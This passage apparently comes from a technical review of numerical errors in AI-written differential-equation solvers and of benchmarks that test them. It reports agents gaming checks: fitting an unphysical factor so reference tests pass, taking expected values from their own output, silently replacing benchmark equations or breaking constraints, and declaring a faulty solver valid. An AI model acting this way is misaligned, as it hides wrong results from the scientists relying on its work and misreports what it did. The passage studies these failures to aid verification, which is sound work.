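An assistant that delivers the requested finite elements or Fourier sum but pairs it with explicit Euler has therefore made the step limit stricter. Adhikari and colleagues' system, in which language models set up finite-element heat simulations, uses implicit Euler by default. It also warns about explicit steps longer than Δx² divided by twice the diffusivity. This is the finite-difference limit for a rod, so some unstable steps on a plate would not trigger the warning. The system has a separate warning for any mostly explicit setting, which covers those steps.

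Even a program that stays within the limit can need a lot of computation. Aluminium with the properties that Adhikari and colleagues list has a diffusivity of 0.000084 square metres per second. On a plate with a one-millimetre grid, explicit time steps can't exceed 0.003 seconds, so simulating ten minutes of heating takes about 200,000 steps. Halving the grid spacing quadruples both the number of points and the number of steps.

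### Numerical diffusion

Replacing the method for a substance carried along by a flow often fails quietly. Suppose the wind carries smoke at speed a, and in one step it moves a fraction C = aΔt/Δx of a cell. C is the Courant number. First-order upwinding computes the slope from the side the wind comes from:

u_new(i) = u(i) − C(u(i) − u(i−1)) = (1 − C)u(i) + C u(i−1).

For C between 0 and 1, each new value is an average of two old ones. The result can't blow up, but repeated averaging spreads the smoke out.

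A Taylor expansion shows by how much. The one-sided difference equals the true slope minus (Δx/2)∂²u/∂x², plus smaller terms, and the explicit time step adds (Δt/2)∂²u/∂t², which equals (a²Δt/2)∂²u/∂x² for a shape moving at speed a. The program therefore solves, to a close approximation,

∂u/∂t + a ∂u/∂x = (aΔx/2)(1 − C) ∂²u/∂x².

The term on the right acts like viscosity, although it isn't part of the original equation. With a = 1, Δx = 0.01 and C = 0.5, its coefficient is 0.0025. If the user asked for a physical viscosity of 0.001, the simulated fluid behaves as if its viscosity were 0.0035.

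A bell-shaped puff with height 1 and standard deviation 0.05 should have a height of 0.75 after one time unit with a viscosity of 0.001. The upwind program gives 0.51. The error is hard to spot in a plot because the puff is smooth, positive and in the right place. It is more serious if the user wants to study viscosity itself. Halving the physical viscosity from 0.001 to 0.0005 only lowers the effective viscosity from 0.0035 to 0.003, so the user may conclude that viscosity hardly matters.

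Shorter time steps make this error larger. With C = 0.1, the false viscosity rises to 0.0045. Refining the grid reduces the error, but slowly. To bring the false viscosity down to a tenth of the physical one with C = 0.5, the user needs Δx = 0.0004, which takes 25 times as many points and 25 times as many steps. A spectral method would represent this puff accurately with far fewer points and no false viscosity from the spatial derivative.

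Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, warn that a PDE solver written by a language model can run and return finite values while being too diffusive or dispersive. When they trained models with a score that included the accuracy of the computed solution, the error was 38 percent lower than with a score that only checked whether the program ran and returned finite output of the right shape. Their prompts left the choice of method open, so the result is evidence about how well a validity check detects poor solvers, not about how often models replace a requested method.

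### Numerical dispersion

Central differences make waves travel too slowly, though they add no false viscosity. For a wave with wavenumber k (2π divided by the wavelength), the central difference (u(i+1) − u(i−1))/(2Δx) gives the true slope multiplied by sin(kΔx)/(kΔx). The wave's crests move at the true speed multiplied by the same factor, as *Group velocity and dispersion* derives. With 10 grid points per wavelength, kΔx is 0.628 and the factor is 0.935, so the wave is about 6.5 percent too slow. By the time the true wave has travelled ten wavelengths, the computed one lags by 0.65 of a wavelength, which puts a trough near where a crest should be.

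| Points per wavelength | Lag, second-order differences | Lag, fourth-order differences |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.0032 |
| 40 | 0.041 | 0.0002 |

The lags are given in wavelengths, after the wave has travelled ten wavelengths with exact time-stepping. A Fourier method has no lag from the spatial derivative at any of these resolutions, because its derivative is exact for every wave with more than two points per wavelength.

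A short burst of waves falls behind faster than its crests do. The burst travels at the true speed times cos(kΔx), which is 0.81 with 10 points per wavelength. At four points per wavelength the burst stands still, and bursts of shorter waves move backwards.

*Group Velocity in Finite Difference Schemes* (Trefethen, 1982) shows how convincing such a result can look. Trefethen simulated a burst travelling along a line, whose correct speed was 1, with eight points per wavelength, central differences in space and leapfrog in time. After two time units the burst should have been centred at 2.5 but had reached only 1.97, so it had moved 26 percent too slowly. It had widened by less than 10 percent, so an intact shape is no evidence that the speed is right. Here too, shorter time steps would have made the error slightly worse, because leapfrog's own error speeds the burst up and cancels part of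 the delay.

Trefethen sees some value in the computation. It was completely wrong point by point but qualitatively correct, and someone who knows the formula can predict the delay. A user who only wants to see a pulse cross the screen may accept the delay, but a seismologist who infers the depth of a rock layer from an arrival time can't.

The error is easier to see with a narrow pulse, because the pulse contains waves of many lengths. The short ones lag most and form a train of ripples behind the main signal. Alford, Kelly and Boore (1974) saw strong dispersion of this kind in wave simulations on coarse grids, and found good agreement with other solutions once the spacing was small enough. But the ripples can look like real echoes in a region with many reflecting surfaces.

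Whether a grid is too coarse depends on the scheme. In *Free and smooth boundaries in 2-D finite-difference schemes for transient elastic waves*, Lombard, Piraux and colleagues (2007) report highly accurate results over 50 wavelengths with 10 grid points per shortest shear wavelength. They used ADER finite-difference schemes, which can reach high order, and a special treatment of the curved surface. Second-order central differences with exact time-stepping would lag by more than three wavelengths over the same distance on that grid.

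## Why short test runs do not show the difference

With 10 grid points per wavelength, a wave computed with second-order central differences lags the exact solution by 0.065 of a wavelength after travelling one wavelength, and by 0.65 after ten. Code that uses this scheme would probably pass a test that stops after one wavelength. Passing a test is evidence that the code uses the requested scheme only if a simpler scheme would have failed, and many ordinary tests don't meet that condition.

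### Too few steps for the error to grow

Suppose a method multiplies an error by G at every step, where |G| is larger than 1. An error that starts at size e₀ has size e₀|G|ⁿ after n steps, so it reaches a visible size E after

n = ln(E/e₀) / ln|G|

steps. This number can be large if |G| is close to 1. Take y′ = −1000(y − cos t) − sin t with y(0) = 1 again, where the exact solution is cos t and explicit Euler needs steps below 0.002. With h = 0.0021, only 5 percent over the limit, G is −1.1. Each step adds a new error d of about h²/2, or 0.0000022, and after n steps these errors add up to d(1 − Gⁿ)/(1 − G). The growing part therefore starts at d/2.1, or about 0.00000105.

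| Steps | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.042 | 0.000006 |
| 48 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| 97 | 0.20 | 0.011 |
| 143 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| 476 | 1.00 | 5 × 10¹³ |

A test that ends at t = 0.1 passes with a tolerance of 0.1 percent, but the same program is useless at t = 0.3. With a step size of h = 0.003, the amplification factor G is −2 and the error reaches 0.01 after 13 steps. With h = 0.00201, G is −1.01 and the error takes 926 steps to reach 0.01, so the run looks right until t = 1.86.

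Some starting points hide the instability completely. For y′ = −1000(y − 1) with y(0) = 1, the initial slope is zero and there is no error to amplify, so explicit Euler returns exactly 1 after any number of steps of any size. Testing that a system at rest stays at rest therefore doesn't show which time-stepping rule the code uses.

Errors in simulated oscillations build up more slowly. A mass on a spring with x′ = v and v′ = −x completes one cycle in 2π time units, and its energy, which is proportional to x² + v², should stay constant. An explicit Euler step changes x to x + hv and v to v − hx, which multiplies the energy by exactly 1 + h². With h = 0.01, the energy grows by 0.01 percent per step. It grows by 0.6 percent in a tenth of a period and 6.5 percent in one period, and after 100 periods it is about 535 times its initial value. The amplitude grows only as the square root of the energy,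 so it is 3 percent too large after one period, which few people would notice on a plot.

*spectroxide* (Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a similar build-up in a program that computes small distortions in the spectrum of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all of the program's roughly 14,500 lines of Rust under the physicists' supervision. The solver leaks a little energy at each step, then corrects for it. The agent chose a form of correction with no physical basis, and each correction added a little false signal. Over hundreds of steps, this signal biased one of the program's main outputs, yet the full test suite passed.

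Other faults can't appear before a certain date in the simulation. *CLM-JAX v3.2.46* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python rewrite of a large land-surface model. The model advances in half-hour steps but updates some quantities only once a year, so a mistake in those updates affects nothing until the run crosses a year boundary. A run that starts on 1 January needs 17,520 steps to get there. The comparison with the original model therefore covered five simulated years, and tests of separate modules could not replace it.

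### One resolution and a loose tolerance

If the error follows E = Ch^p, a single run gives one equation for two unknowns, C and p. Explicit Euler's error on the cooling cup is 0.0192 at t = 1 with h = 0.1, which fits C = 0.192 and p = 1, C = 1.92 and p = 2, or C = 192 and p = 4. In a second run with h = 0.05, these combinations would give errors of 0.0096, 0.0048 and 0.0012. The actual error is 0.0094, which is close to the prediction for p = 1. If the exact answer is also unknown, the user needs a third run to find p.

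A test can distinguish two methods only if its tolerance lies between their errors. With h = 0.01, explicit Euler has an error of 0.5 percent on the cup problem, so it passes a test that allows 1 percent. For a user who asked for RK4 with h = 0.1, a tolerance of 0.00001 is much better, because it is well above RK4's error and far below Euler's. No tolerance can separate explicit from implicit Euler on this problem, since their errors are almost the same size and differ mainly in sign.

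Agreement with stored values can also hide a fault in the equations. In one *Solver to System* case, Gemini 3.7 examined a wave solver with a spurious forcing term that violated conservation laws. The model ran the code, found that the saved values matched the expected ones within tolerance, and declared the solver valid.

Judging by eye is even less strict. On a plot 400 pixels high that covers values from −1 to 1, an error of 0.005 moves the curve by one pixel. A solution can also look smooth even when the quantities computed from it are wrong. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* describes a program whose time step was too long for its grid. Its temperature fields were smooth, but the stresses it predicted were wrong by a factor of three.

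Plots can still be very useful when they include an independent curve. Baker and his co-authors judged the agent's work mostly through plots and printed diagnostics, and they found faults by comparing the results with published ones. A logarithmic plot of the error also gives an early warning. In the run with h = 0.0021, the error soon rises in a straight line on this plot, growing by a factor of ten every 24 steps, long before the solution looks wrong.

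### Mild parameters and a single test point

Stiffness and short wavelengths often depend on a parameter, and people tend to test with a convenient value. The Van der Pol oscillator is easy to solve at μ = 1 and very stiff at μ = 1000. *Integrating Slides, Mathematics, and Simulation in One Page* (2026) describes teaching simulations written with the help of generative AI. One of them models an electromagnetic pulse with the Yee scheme, which makes short waves travel too slowly. In a dense material, the error was 1.0 percent for a wide pulse, within the 2 percent tolerance, and 27 percent for a narrow one. The code was the same in both runs and contained no bug. A stress test revealed the failure by setting every control to its extremes and trying 40 random combinations for each simulation.

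A coarse grid is also a mild test, because the longest stable time step for explicit Euler on a heated rod shrinks with the square of the grid spacing. *AutoNumerics* (2026) describes a system in which several agents write PDE solvers. The system first debugs each program on a coarse grid to save computation, then moves it to a fine grid, where it treats any failure as a stability problem and adjusts the time step. This is sensible if the agents may choose the method. But if the user asked for an implicit method, failure on the fine grid is the best sign that the code is explicit, and shortening the time step removes that sign.

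*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes a larger project in which Claude Opus 4.6 spent a few days writing a solver for the equations that govern light and matter in the early universe. The target was agreement within 0.1 percent with CLASS, an established program for the same calculation, and the agent used the CLASS source code as the reference for its tests. For a while, those tests covered only one set of cosmological parameters, which greatly reduced the number of bugs they could find. The finished solver agreed with CLASS to better than 1 percent across its various outputs, but it was not acceptably accurate in every regime.

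These equations also have a stiff stage, in which photons scatter off matter far faster than the universe expands. Lewis (2026), in *CAMB 2*, explains that CAMB, the other standard program, replaces the stiff equations with an approximation during that stage and then uses an adaptive explicit method. The solver in *DISCO-DJ I* (2023) instead uses a high-order implicit Runge–Kutta method. A test that begins after the stiff stage would not distinguish the two approaches. As an illustration, Mishra-Sharma suggests that an agent's changelog entry might record a switch from Tsit5 to the implicit method Kvaerno5 because the system was too stiff. This is not evidence that the agent made the switch.

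Wide test coverage would have been especially valuable in a related project, where an agent made a correction that fitted only one cosmology. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a program of about 2,100 lines that Claude Code wrote under Nguyen's supervision to predict how galaxies cluster. Late in the project, two of the program's nine outputs still differed from the reference program's by 1 to 2 percent. The agent multiplied one term by an adjustable number α, searched values from 0 to 1, and found that α = 0.27 brought all nine errors below 1 percent, and every reference test passed.

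Nguyen rejected the correction because α appeared in neither the theory nor the reference program. The agent had fitted it to one cosmology at one moment in cosmic history, so Nguyen expected it to give wrong predictions for other cosmologies and times. The proper fix changed three lines and needed no adjustable number. In the cooling cup example with h = 0.1, multiplying explicit Euler's result by 1.055 similarly makes it almost exact at t = 1 but leaves it 5 percent too low at t = 2.

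Nguyen's project had included tests at additional cosmologies from the start, but they did not catch the problem. Setting α to 0 exposed the correction by pushing errors in other outputs above 1 percent, which showed that α was compensating for a structural fault. This is a single case, but Lewis saw something similar when agents helped to rewrite CAMB. The agents were good at finding a small change that made the tests pass, but the change could rest on a numerical coincidence. Those tests covered more than 100 sets of parameters, and Lewis still had to reject patches that passed them.

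### Expected values from the code itself

Suppose an agent writes a function called implicit_step that contains explicit Euler, runs it once on the cooling cup with h = 0.2, and gets 0.8. It then writes a test that expects 0.8. The test passes as long as the function uses explicit Euler. If someone later corrects the function to use implicit Euler, the result becomes 0.833 and the test fails.

In Baker and colleagues' program, a stray division made one process that creates photons about 10¹¹ times too weak, but 375 tests still passed. The agent had taken the expected value for every test sensitive to this process from the program's own output. The fault made no visible difference when the simulation injected heat, because another process dominates there. The physicists discovered it when they injected photons instead and compared the result with published work. This was an error in the physics,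 but a substituted solver would also pass tests built this way.

A test can miss an error because its signal is too strong. In the same project, a wrong formula removed a slight cooling effect entirely, but the tests injected heat that produced a signal thousands of times larger, so none of the numerical output revealed the mistake. One of the physicists noticed it while reading the formula in the draft of the paper.

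*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* examined 249 runs in which agents finished a finite-element task and submitted wrong code. The agents' tests left out important cases in 73.1 percent of these runs, the agents relied on generic consistency checks in 70.3 percent, and the tests contained the same error as the code in 28.5 percent. Language models classified the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, these figures don't show how often agents test badly overall. The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding* warns that assistants may also change a test so that it passes.

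### Clipping

Code that keeps values within a permitted range can make an obvious failure look like a believable answer. Let y be the fraction of a surface covered by a gas, which must lie between 0 and 1, and suppose it obeys y′ = −50(y − 0.3). The true solution quickly settles at 0.3 from any starting value. Without that limit, explicit Euler with h = 0.1 multiplies the distance from 0.3 by −4 at each step, so a run that starts from 1 gives the impossible value −2.5 after one step.

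Now suppose the program replaces every value below 0 with 0 and every value above 1 with 1. The first step gives −2.5, which becomes 0, and the second gives 1.5, which becomes 1. The values then alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If the program reports only an average over time, the user sees a steady 0.5 instead of 0.3. If it saves every second step, the user sees a constant 1. Replacing "not a number" with 0 can also hide a failure.

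Some well-tested schemes limit values to keep densities positive, so a limit is not always a mistake. Counting how often the limit takes effect is a simple precaution. Implicit Euler with the same step gives 0.417, 0.319 and 0.303 and never leaves the permitted range, so a count above zero on this problem would be a clear warning. Halving the step is also a useful check, because it changes the clipped explicit program's average from 0.5 to 0.375. Letting the program stop or display the failure is safer still. The teaching simulations with the electromagnetic pulse do this by reporting an RK4 run as divergent when it diverges.

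### A small set of runs that exposes the difference

About six runs can cover most of these conditions. If the simulation is large, the user can do these runs on a small problem, as long as the program calls the same time-stepping function for both.

| Run | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem with h, h/2 and h/4 | A lower order than requested | Explicit in place of implicit Euler, and wrong equations |
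| Full intended length | Slow drift and slowly growing errors | Low accuracy where errors die out |
| Stiffest intended parameters with a long step | An explicit method in place of an implicit one | A low order, and growth hidden by clipping |
| Same problem with an independent integrator | Expected values taken from the code itself | A mistake in equations that both programs share |

The three runs with different steps measure the order, but both Euler methods have order 1, so the runs can't show which one the program uses. Convergence also doesn't show that the program solves the right equations. In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) inserted five bugs, one at a time, into a correct program that computes the electrical impedance around a heart catheter. All five versions converged on finer grids. One of them gave 94.16 ohms, about 0.2 percent from the true value, although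 it treated a grounded boundary as insulating. A separate program written by the language model Qwen 3.8 never solved the equation. Its answer was too small by a factor of 1.5 million, but it still converged, with an observed order of 1.2.

A correct implementation of the requested scheme can still show a low observed order. Dovelos measured an order of 1.09 for quadratic elements in a standard finite-element package, because the mesh was too coarse near the corners of the electrode. *foap4* (2026) reports orders between 1.7 and 1.8 in one measure of the error for a correct scheme that is at best second-order, and attributes the shortfall to the way the scheme flattens peaks. In *GAV* (2026), an agent simulating flow around polygonal obstacles found that finer grids did not consistently reduce the error, because the shape of the obstacles changed with the grid. It is best to measure the order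 first on a smooth problem with a simple shape, and then on the real problem.

The long run should last as long as the simulation the user needs. In chaotic models, rounding errors alone eventually produce large differences between two correct programs. To estimate this effect, Yuan and colleagues ran the original land model ten more times, each with the initial soil temperature changed by about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees. The typical difference between these runs showed how much disagreement to expect from rounding. During development, every mistake in the new program raised its disagreement with the original well above that level.

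The stiff run needs a step well beyond the explicit limit and a start away from the slow solution. In the cos t problem with a rate of 1000 and a step of 0.01, starting at 1.5 instead of 1 creates a gap of 0.5. In ten steps, explicit Euler increases this gap to about 1.7 billion, while implicit Euler practically eliminates it.

An independent integrator is most informative if it handles the difficult part of the problem differently. *Dark matter-baryons elastic coupling* (2026) compared CLASS, which uses an approximation for the stiff stage, with SymBoltz, which solves the full stiff system with implicit methods. The results were compatible, and the differences reached 2 percent only for very strong coupling and at scales where such programs are known to be less precise. This agreement supports the approximation, but the comparison would not have revealed a mistake in the physical equations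 shared by both programs.

An adaptive explicit solver could pass every run in the table, because it shortens its steps whenever the problem becomes stiff. Its answers would be accurate, but a user who asked for an implicit method would not get the long steps that such a method allows. The difference shows in the step count, since an explicit Runge–Kutta solver needs hundreds of steps per time unit on the cos t problem, while implicit Euler used ten.

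## What has been measured about AI-written solvers

A step count can show what kind of solver one program uses. Measuring how often assistants deliver simple solvers requires many programs written under the same instructions, and the meaning of the resulting rate depends on those instructions. A model that uses explicit Euler in nine out of ten programs when the prompt doesn't specify a scheme might still deliver BDF whenever a user asks for it.

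### Schemes that models choose for themselves

*CodePDE* (Li, Marwah and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models on writing solvers for five kinds of PDE. The newest models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the first half of 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. Each prompt gave the equation, its conditions and an empty Python function to fill in, but named no numerical scheme. For the time-dependent equations, the prompt also suggested considering smaller internal time steps for stability. This may have steered models towards explicit methods, since a suitable implicit method doesn't need short steps to be stable.

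Each model wrote 32 programs for each equation and had up to four chances to repair a program that crashed or returned invalid numbers. On average, 41 percent of the programs ran on the first attempt and 84 percent after repairs.

The detailed count of schemes covers only one of the five, the Burgers equation:

∂u/∂t + ∂(u²/2)/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x².

Here u is a velocity that carries itself, so the fast parts of a wave catch up with the slow parts ahead and the front steepens. The viscosity ν stops the front from becoming a jump.

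| Part of the solver | Most common choice | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Finite differences | DeepSeek-R1 favoured spectral methods, and QwQ-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 also used them often. GPT-4.1 and o3 used finite volumes more than the other models did. |
| Time | Explicit Euler | DeepSeek-R1 favoured IMEX methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen-2.5-Max and o3 used higher-order Runge–Kutta methods more often than most. |
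| Transport term | Central differences | Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured upwinding, and o3 often used a Lax–Friedrichs scheme, which adds diffusion to keep steep fronts stable. |

A finite-volume method stores the average value in each cell and computes the flow between neighbouring cells. An IMEX method treats one part of the equation implicitly and the rest explicitly. For the Burgers equation, the natural choice is to treat the viscous term implicitly, because it imposes the strictest limit on the time step.

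For example, suppose ν = 0.01, the grid has 1,000 cells on an interval of length 1, and speeds don't exceed 1. The viscous term limits explicit Euler to steps of Δx²/(2ν) = 0.00005, so it needs 20,000 steps to reach t = 1. An IMEX method that removes this limit can take steps of about 0.001, set by the transport term, and needs about 1,000. Explicit Euler is still workable here because each step takes little computation, and a graphics processor can run 20,000 of them quickly. The steps are also so short that the method's low order adds little error.

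Li and colleagues compared each program's output with stored reference answers. They also wrote a careful solver of their own for each equation. Their solver for Burgers was a spectral method with an error of 0.036 percent, and for ten of the 16 models, the best of the 32 programs had a lower error. Two of the team's solvers for other equations used explicit Euler, so choosing Euler isn't in itself a sign of poor work.

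A user who asks once can't expect the best of 32 programs, because choosing the best requires a reference answer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the error on the Burgers equation was 0.026 percent with this selection, 0.46 percent without it, and 1.0 percent without selection or repairs. For the compressible Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a gas with viscosity, the errors were 4.3, 30, and 66 percent, in the same order.

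The count of schemes also depends on how accurately two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, labelled each program from its code. One of them, o3, was also among the models tested. The prompt told the tested models to explain their code in comments, so a comment naming RK4 above an Euler update could have led to a wrong label. A few such errors would hardly change the finding that simple schemes dominate, but they would matter much more in a study of substitution, which has to detect mismatches between comments and code.

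Code written by stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3 tended to use adaptive time steps. In a PDE program, this can mean that the code just recalculates the stability limit as the speeds change and doesn't estimate its error.

### What convergence tests and error scores leave out

Li and colleagues also ran the programs on successively finer grids. A program passed if its solutions changed less with each refinement. GPT-4o mini's programs failed only 8.6 percent of the time, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model's frequent use of simple first-order methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 wrote many more high-order solvers and still had fairly low failure rates. On the compressible Navier–Stokes equations, the average failure rate across all models was 60.5 percent.

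GPT-4o mini's solvers had a low failure rate but were inaccurate. All 32 of its Burgers programs ran after repairs, but the best of them had an error of 99 percent. On Darcy flow, which describes the pressure of a fluid seeping through porous material, its lowest error was 100 percent. A program that returned zero everywhere would also have an error of 100 percent, and its results would be identical on every grid.

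When GPT-4o mini received several of the best programs from the first stage, along with their errors and running times, it wrote a Burgers solver with an error of 0.026 percent. This shows that the model could produce a working solver when it had good examples to build on, but not that it could have found a good scheme unaided, because all models received the same starting programs.

The order measured in such a test also reveals little about the time-stepping rule. If explicit Euler runs at the viscous limit, halving Δx cuts the time step to a quarter. Euler's error is proportional to the time step, so it also falls to a quarter, and the program appears second-order. The same program with RK4 would appear second-order too, because central differences limit its accuracy. To tell the two apart, a tester has to vary the time step on a fixed grid.

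A program that matches stored answers more closely is not necessarily closer to the true solution, as the advection equation, ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, shows. Its solution is the starting shape moved along at speed β, so a program can write it down directly, apart from interpolation between grid points. Li and colleagues did this in their own solver, and its error against the stored answers was 0.10 percent. Fazliani and Udell explain that a finite-volume method had produced those answers. Error figures led the models in their system to switch from a scheme based on the exact formula to a second-order finite-volume scheme, the same kind of method that had produced the stored answers. With DeepSeek-R1, the error fell to 0.05 percent.

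The models had the most trouble with the reaction–diffusion equation, ∂u/∂t = ν ∂²u/∂x² + ρu(1 − u). Without diffusion, each point follows u′ = ρu(1 − u), which can be solved exactly, and after a time h a value u becomes ue^(ρh)/(1 − u + ue^(ρh)). With u = 0.1, ρ = 1 and h = 0.5, this formula gives 0.155, while one explicit Euler step gives 0.145. Li and colleagues used the formula for the reaction and explicit Euler for the diffusion, with an error of 0.23 percent. The models usually approximated both parts. GPT-4o's best program had an error of 2.0 percent, and the best programs from most other models had errors between 10 and 22 percent.

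Fazliani and Udell have the model analyse the equation before it writes any code, including whether the equation can be split into simpler parts. On this problem, all 32 first drafts used the exact formula for the reaction. The final error was 0.23 percent with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They report that their system's solvers converge better than those produced by the methods they compared it with. The models were from the same generation as those in *CodePDE*, so the choice of scheme depended partly on the procedure and not only on the models' knowledge.

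However, the earlier errors are oddly similar in size. The best programs from six models and a solver built with the established Python package py-pde all had errors of about 22 percent. Programs that are merely inaccurate would normally be wrong by different amounts. On a smooth problem like this one, a purely numerical solver with short enough steps should also approach the same answer as one that uses the formula. The stored answers may therefore favour the method that produced them, in which case the scores exaggerate the harm done by the simpler choice.

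### When the request names a software library

*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) tests newer models on 645 PDE problems on 14 kinds of domain, including discs, stars and gears. The prompt tells the model to use a finite-element library, either DOLFINx or Firedrake (both called from Python) or deal.II (written in C++), and includes a guide to the library's commands. Requiring a finite-element library implies a class of spatial methods, but the model chooses the mesh, the elements and the time-stepping rule.

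A program has to pass three tests in order. It must run and return valid numbers, its error must be at most ten times that of a well-configured solver (or 0.0001 percent, if that is larger), and it must take no more than three times as long. The median error limit is 0.23 percent.

| Library | Problems | Best first-attempt pass rate | GPT-5.4, first attempt | GPT-5.4, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
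| DOLFINx | 645 | 54.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 46.0% | 59.8% |
| Firedrake | 510 | 45.9% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 38.0% | 43.7% |
| deal.II | 313 | 32.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 19.2% | 26.8% |

For most systems, the main cause of failure was code that didn't run. But many programs from strong models ran and then failed later tests of accuracy or speed. With Firedrake, 40.2 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs were too inaccurate and 32.4 percent passed. With deal.II, 35.1 percent were accurate but too slow, which was also more than the share that passed. Checking only whether the code ran would have missed these failures.

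Some of the failures would not bother an ordinary user. Gemini 3.1 Pro's program for a problem about a substance that drifts and spreads failed because its error was 0.099 percent and the limit was 0.090 percent. Its program for the deformation of an elastic quarter-disc was about 35 times more accurate than the test required, but failed because it took 7.5 seconds and the limit was 4.8.

Other failures reflect difficulty with the numerical method. GPT-5.4 passed 34.4 percent of the DOLFINx problems on the Stokes equations, which describe slow flow of a thick fluid, and no other system reached 25 percent. The program has to approximate velocity and pressure together, and some natural pairs of elements for the two give a meaningless pressure. An assistant that picks such a pair has used the finite element method, as requested, but its solution lacks the accuracy the user expected.

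In a separate trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro received a working program with the numerical parts left blank. Its pass rate rose by only two to four percentage points, so unfamiliar library commands explain few of its failures. In the main test, adding agent software around the model didn't help much either. With Li and colleagues' procedure, GPT-5.4 passed 44.7 percent of the DOLFINx problems, slightly fewer than it passed alone. But these agents didn't receive the results of running their code, so they lacked much of an agent's usual advantage.

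Some programs reported enough diagnostic data to calculate a Courant number, which compares the time step with the mesh size. For passing programs on heat-like problems, the average ranged from 46 for GPT-5.4 to about 6,800 for a small agent that passed very few problems. Explicit methods usually become unstable when this number is near 1, so at least some programs almost certainly used implicit steps. The average can't show how many, because a few very long steps can dominate it.

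In the four DOLFINx programs that *PDEAgent-Bench* describes in detail, Gemini 3.1 Pro used quadratic elements, one order above linear "tent" elements. Newer models therefore don't always fall back on the simplest scheme. But the instructions changed along with the models, so either or both could explain the contrast with the Burgers programs. An implicit step is much easier to write with a finite-element library than from an empty Python function.

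### Whether a pass shows that the model used the library

The benchmark runs and times each program and compares the returned values with the reference. It does not inspect the numerical method, apart from optional details that the program reports about itself. An assistant told to use DOLFINx could therefore pass with finite differences written in plain Python, provided the answer was accurate and the program was fast enough.

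Suppose the task is the Poisson equation on a square of side 1 with the exact solution sin(πx) sin(πy). The five-point formula has a relative error of about π²Δx²/12. With 50 cells along each side, this is 0.033 percent, well inside the median limit. Meeting the strictest limit, 0.0001 percent, would take about 900 cells along each side. On a disc or a gear, a simple finite-difference program would approximate the edge with a staircase of grid cells, which would make it much less likely to pass. A switch to finite differences is therefore most likely to go undetected on rectangles, where it also does the least harm.

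An even simpler program could pass without solving any equation. For 536 of the 645 problems, the benchmark's designers chose a formula for the solution first and worked out the rest of the problem from it. The prompt doesn't identify this formula as the solution, but in all four of the detailed examples it gives the same formula for the values on the edge. In one of them, both the edge values and the solution inside are sin(πx) sin(πy). A program could copy this formula to every grid point and get an error of zero.

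Gemini 3.1 Pro did not do this in those four examples. Its programs built meshes and solved for the unknown values, and their errors were small but not zero. It is still a realistic possibility, because 125 of the passing programs in Linghu and Wang's main experiment returned an exact solution that the agent had derived itself. A high pass rate on this kind of benchmark shows that a model can produce accurate numbers under the stated conditions. Someone would still have to read or modify the programs to find out how many used the library's method.

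### When the request fixes the method

Qiu and colleagues' physics tasks are more relevant here, because the paper an agent must reproduce specifies the algorithm. Their best agent scored 78 out of 100 for methodology, 43 for code and 21 for data accuracy. An agent can evidently describe the right method much better than it can implement it. The replacement of DMRG with exact diagonalisation fits this pattern.

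However, the gaps between these scores don't measure how often the AI substituted a simpler solver, because ordinary bugs such as the missing factor of i also lower the scores.

Yu and colleagues counted six silent changes in 30 runs, a rate of 20 percent, but the runs involved machine-learning papers. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 8 to 39 percent, if the runs were independent. The rate can't be applied to numerical code, because an agent that shrinks a training set after a failed download is under different pressure from one that has to write a Newton solver.

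In 2025, Rackauckas described asking an agent to translate a set of benchmark problems directly from Fortran. For one chemical system, the agent replaced most of the reactions with what it called "simplified generic chemistry". A direct translation should have kept the original reactions, because a benchmark requires everyone to solve the same problem.

The agent replaced the equations, not the integrator, so this isn't a solver substitution. A solver comparison on the translated system could still run without errors and give accurate timings, but for a different problem from the intended one. This single case shows that such a replacement can happen, but not how often.

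Linghu and Wang had the most suitable material for counting substituted solvers, because some of their guidance specified which integrator to use. Their main experiment had 1,037 passing runs, excluding programs that returned an exact solution. But they accepted any genuine numerical solver, so they did not count the runs that used a different solver from the one specified.

### What a count of substitutions would need

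To count substitutions, a study has to record what the user asked for, what the code executes and what the assistant told the user. The table shows how much of this each study records.

| Study | What the instructions fixed | What the researchers checked about the method |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The equation only | Which scheme each Burgers program used, according to language models that read the code |
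| *PDEAgent-Bench* | The equation and the library | Accuracy and running time, with optional details reported by the program |
| Linghu and Wang | In two of three sets of guidance, the difference formula, integrator and refinement | Whether the program used a genuine numerical solver |
| Qiu and colleagues | The algorithm in a physics paper | Scores for methodology, code and data, with examples of replaced algorithms |
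| Yu and colleagues | The protocol of a machine-learning paper | Whether the agent silently broke a constraint |

None of these studies asks for a specific integrator and counts how often the program silently uses another, so the rate of solver substitution can't be estimated from them, even roughly. A high share of explicit Euler in the Burgers programs could occur with a very low substitution rate, if models follow instructions well, or with a high one, if they fall back on their usual schemes when the requested method is hard to write.

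A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give a model the same stiff problem many times, sometimes asking for implicit Euler and sometimes leaving the method open. The open prompts would show which methods the model uses by default, and comparing the two sets of results would show the effect of the instruction. The problem should need a nonlinear solver at each step, because an implicit step for a linear equation takes only one line of algebra and the model would be less likely to replace it with a simpler method.

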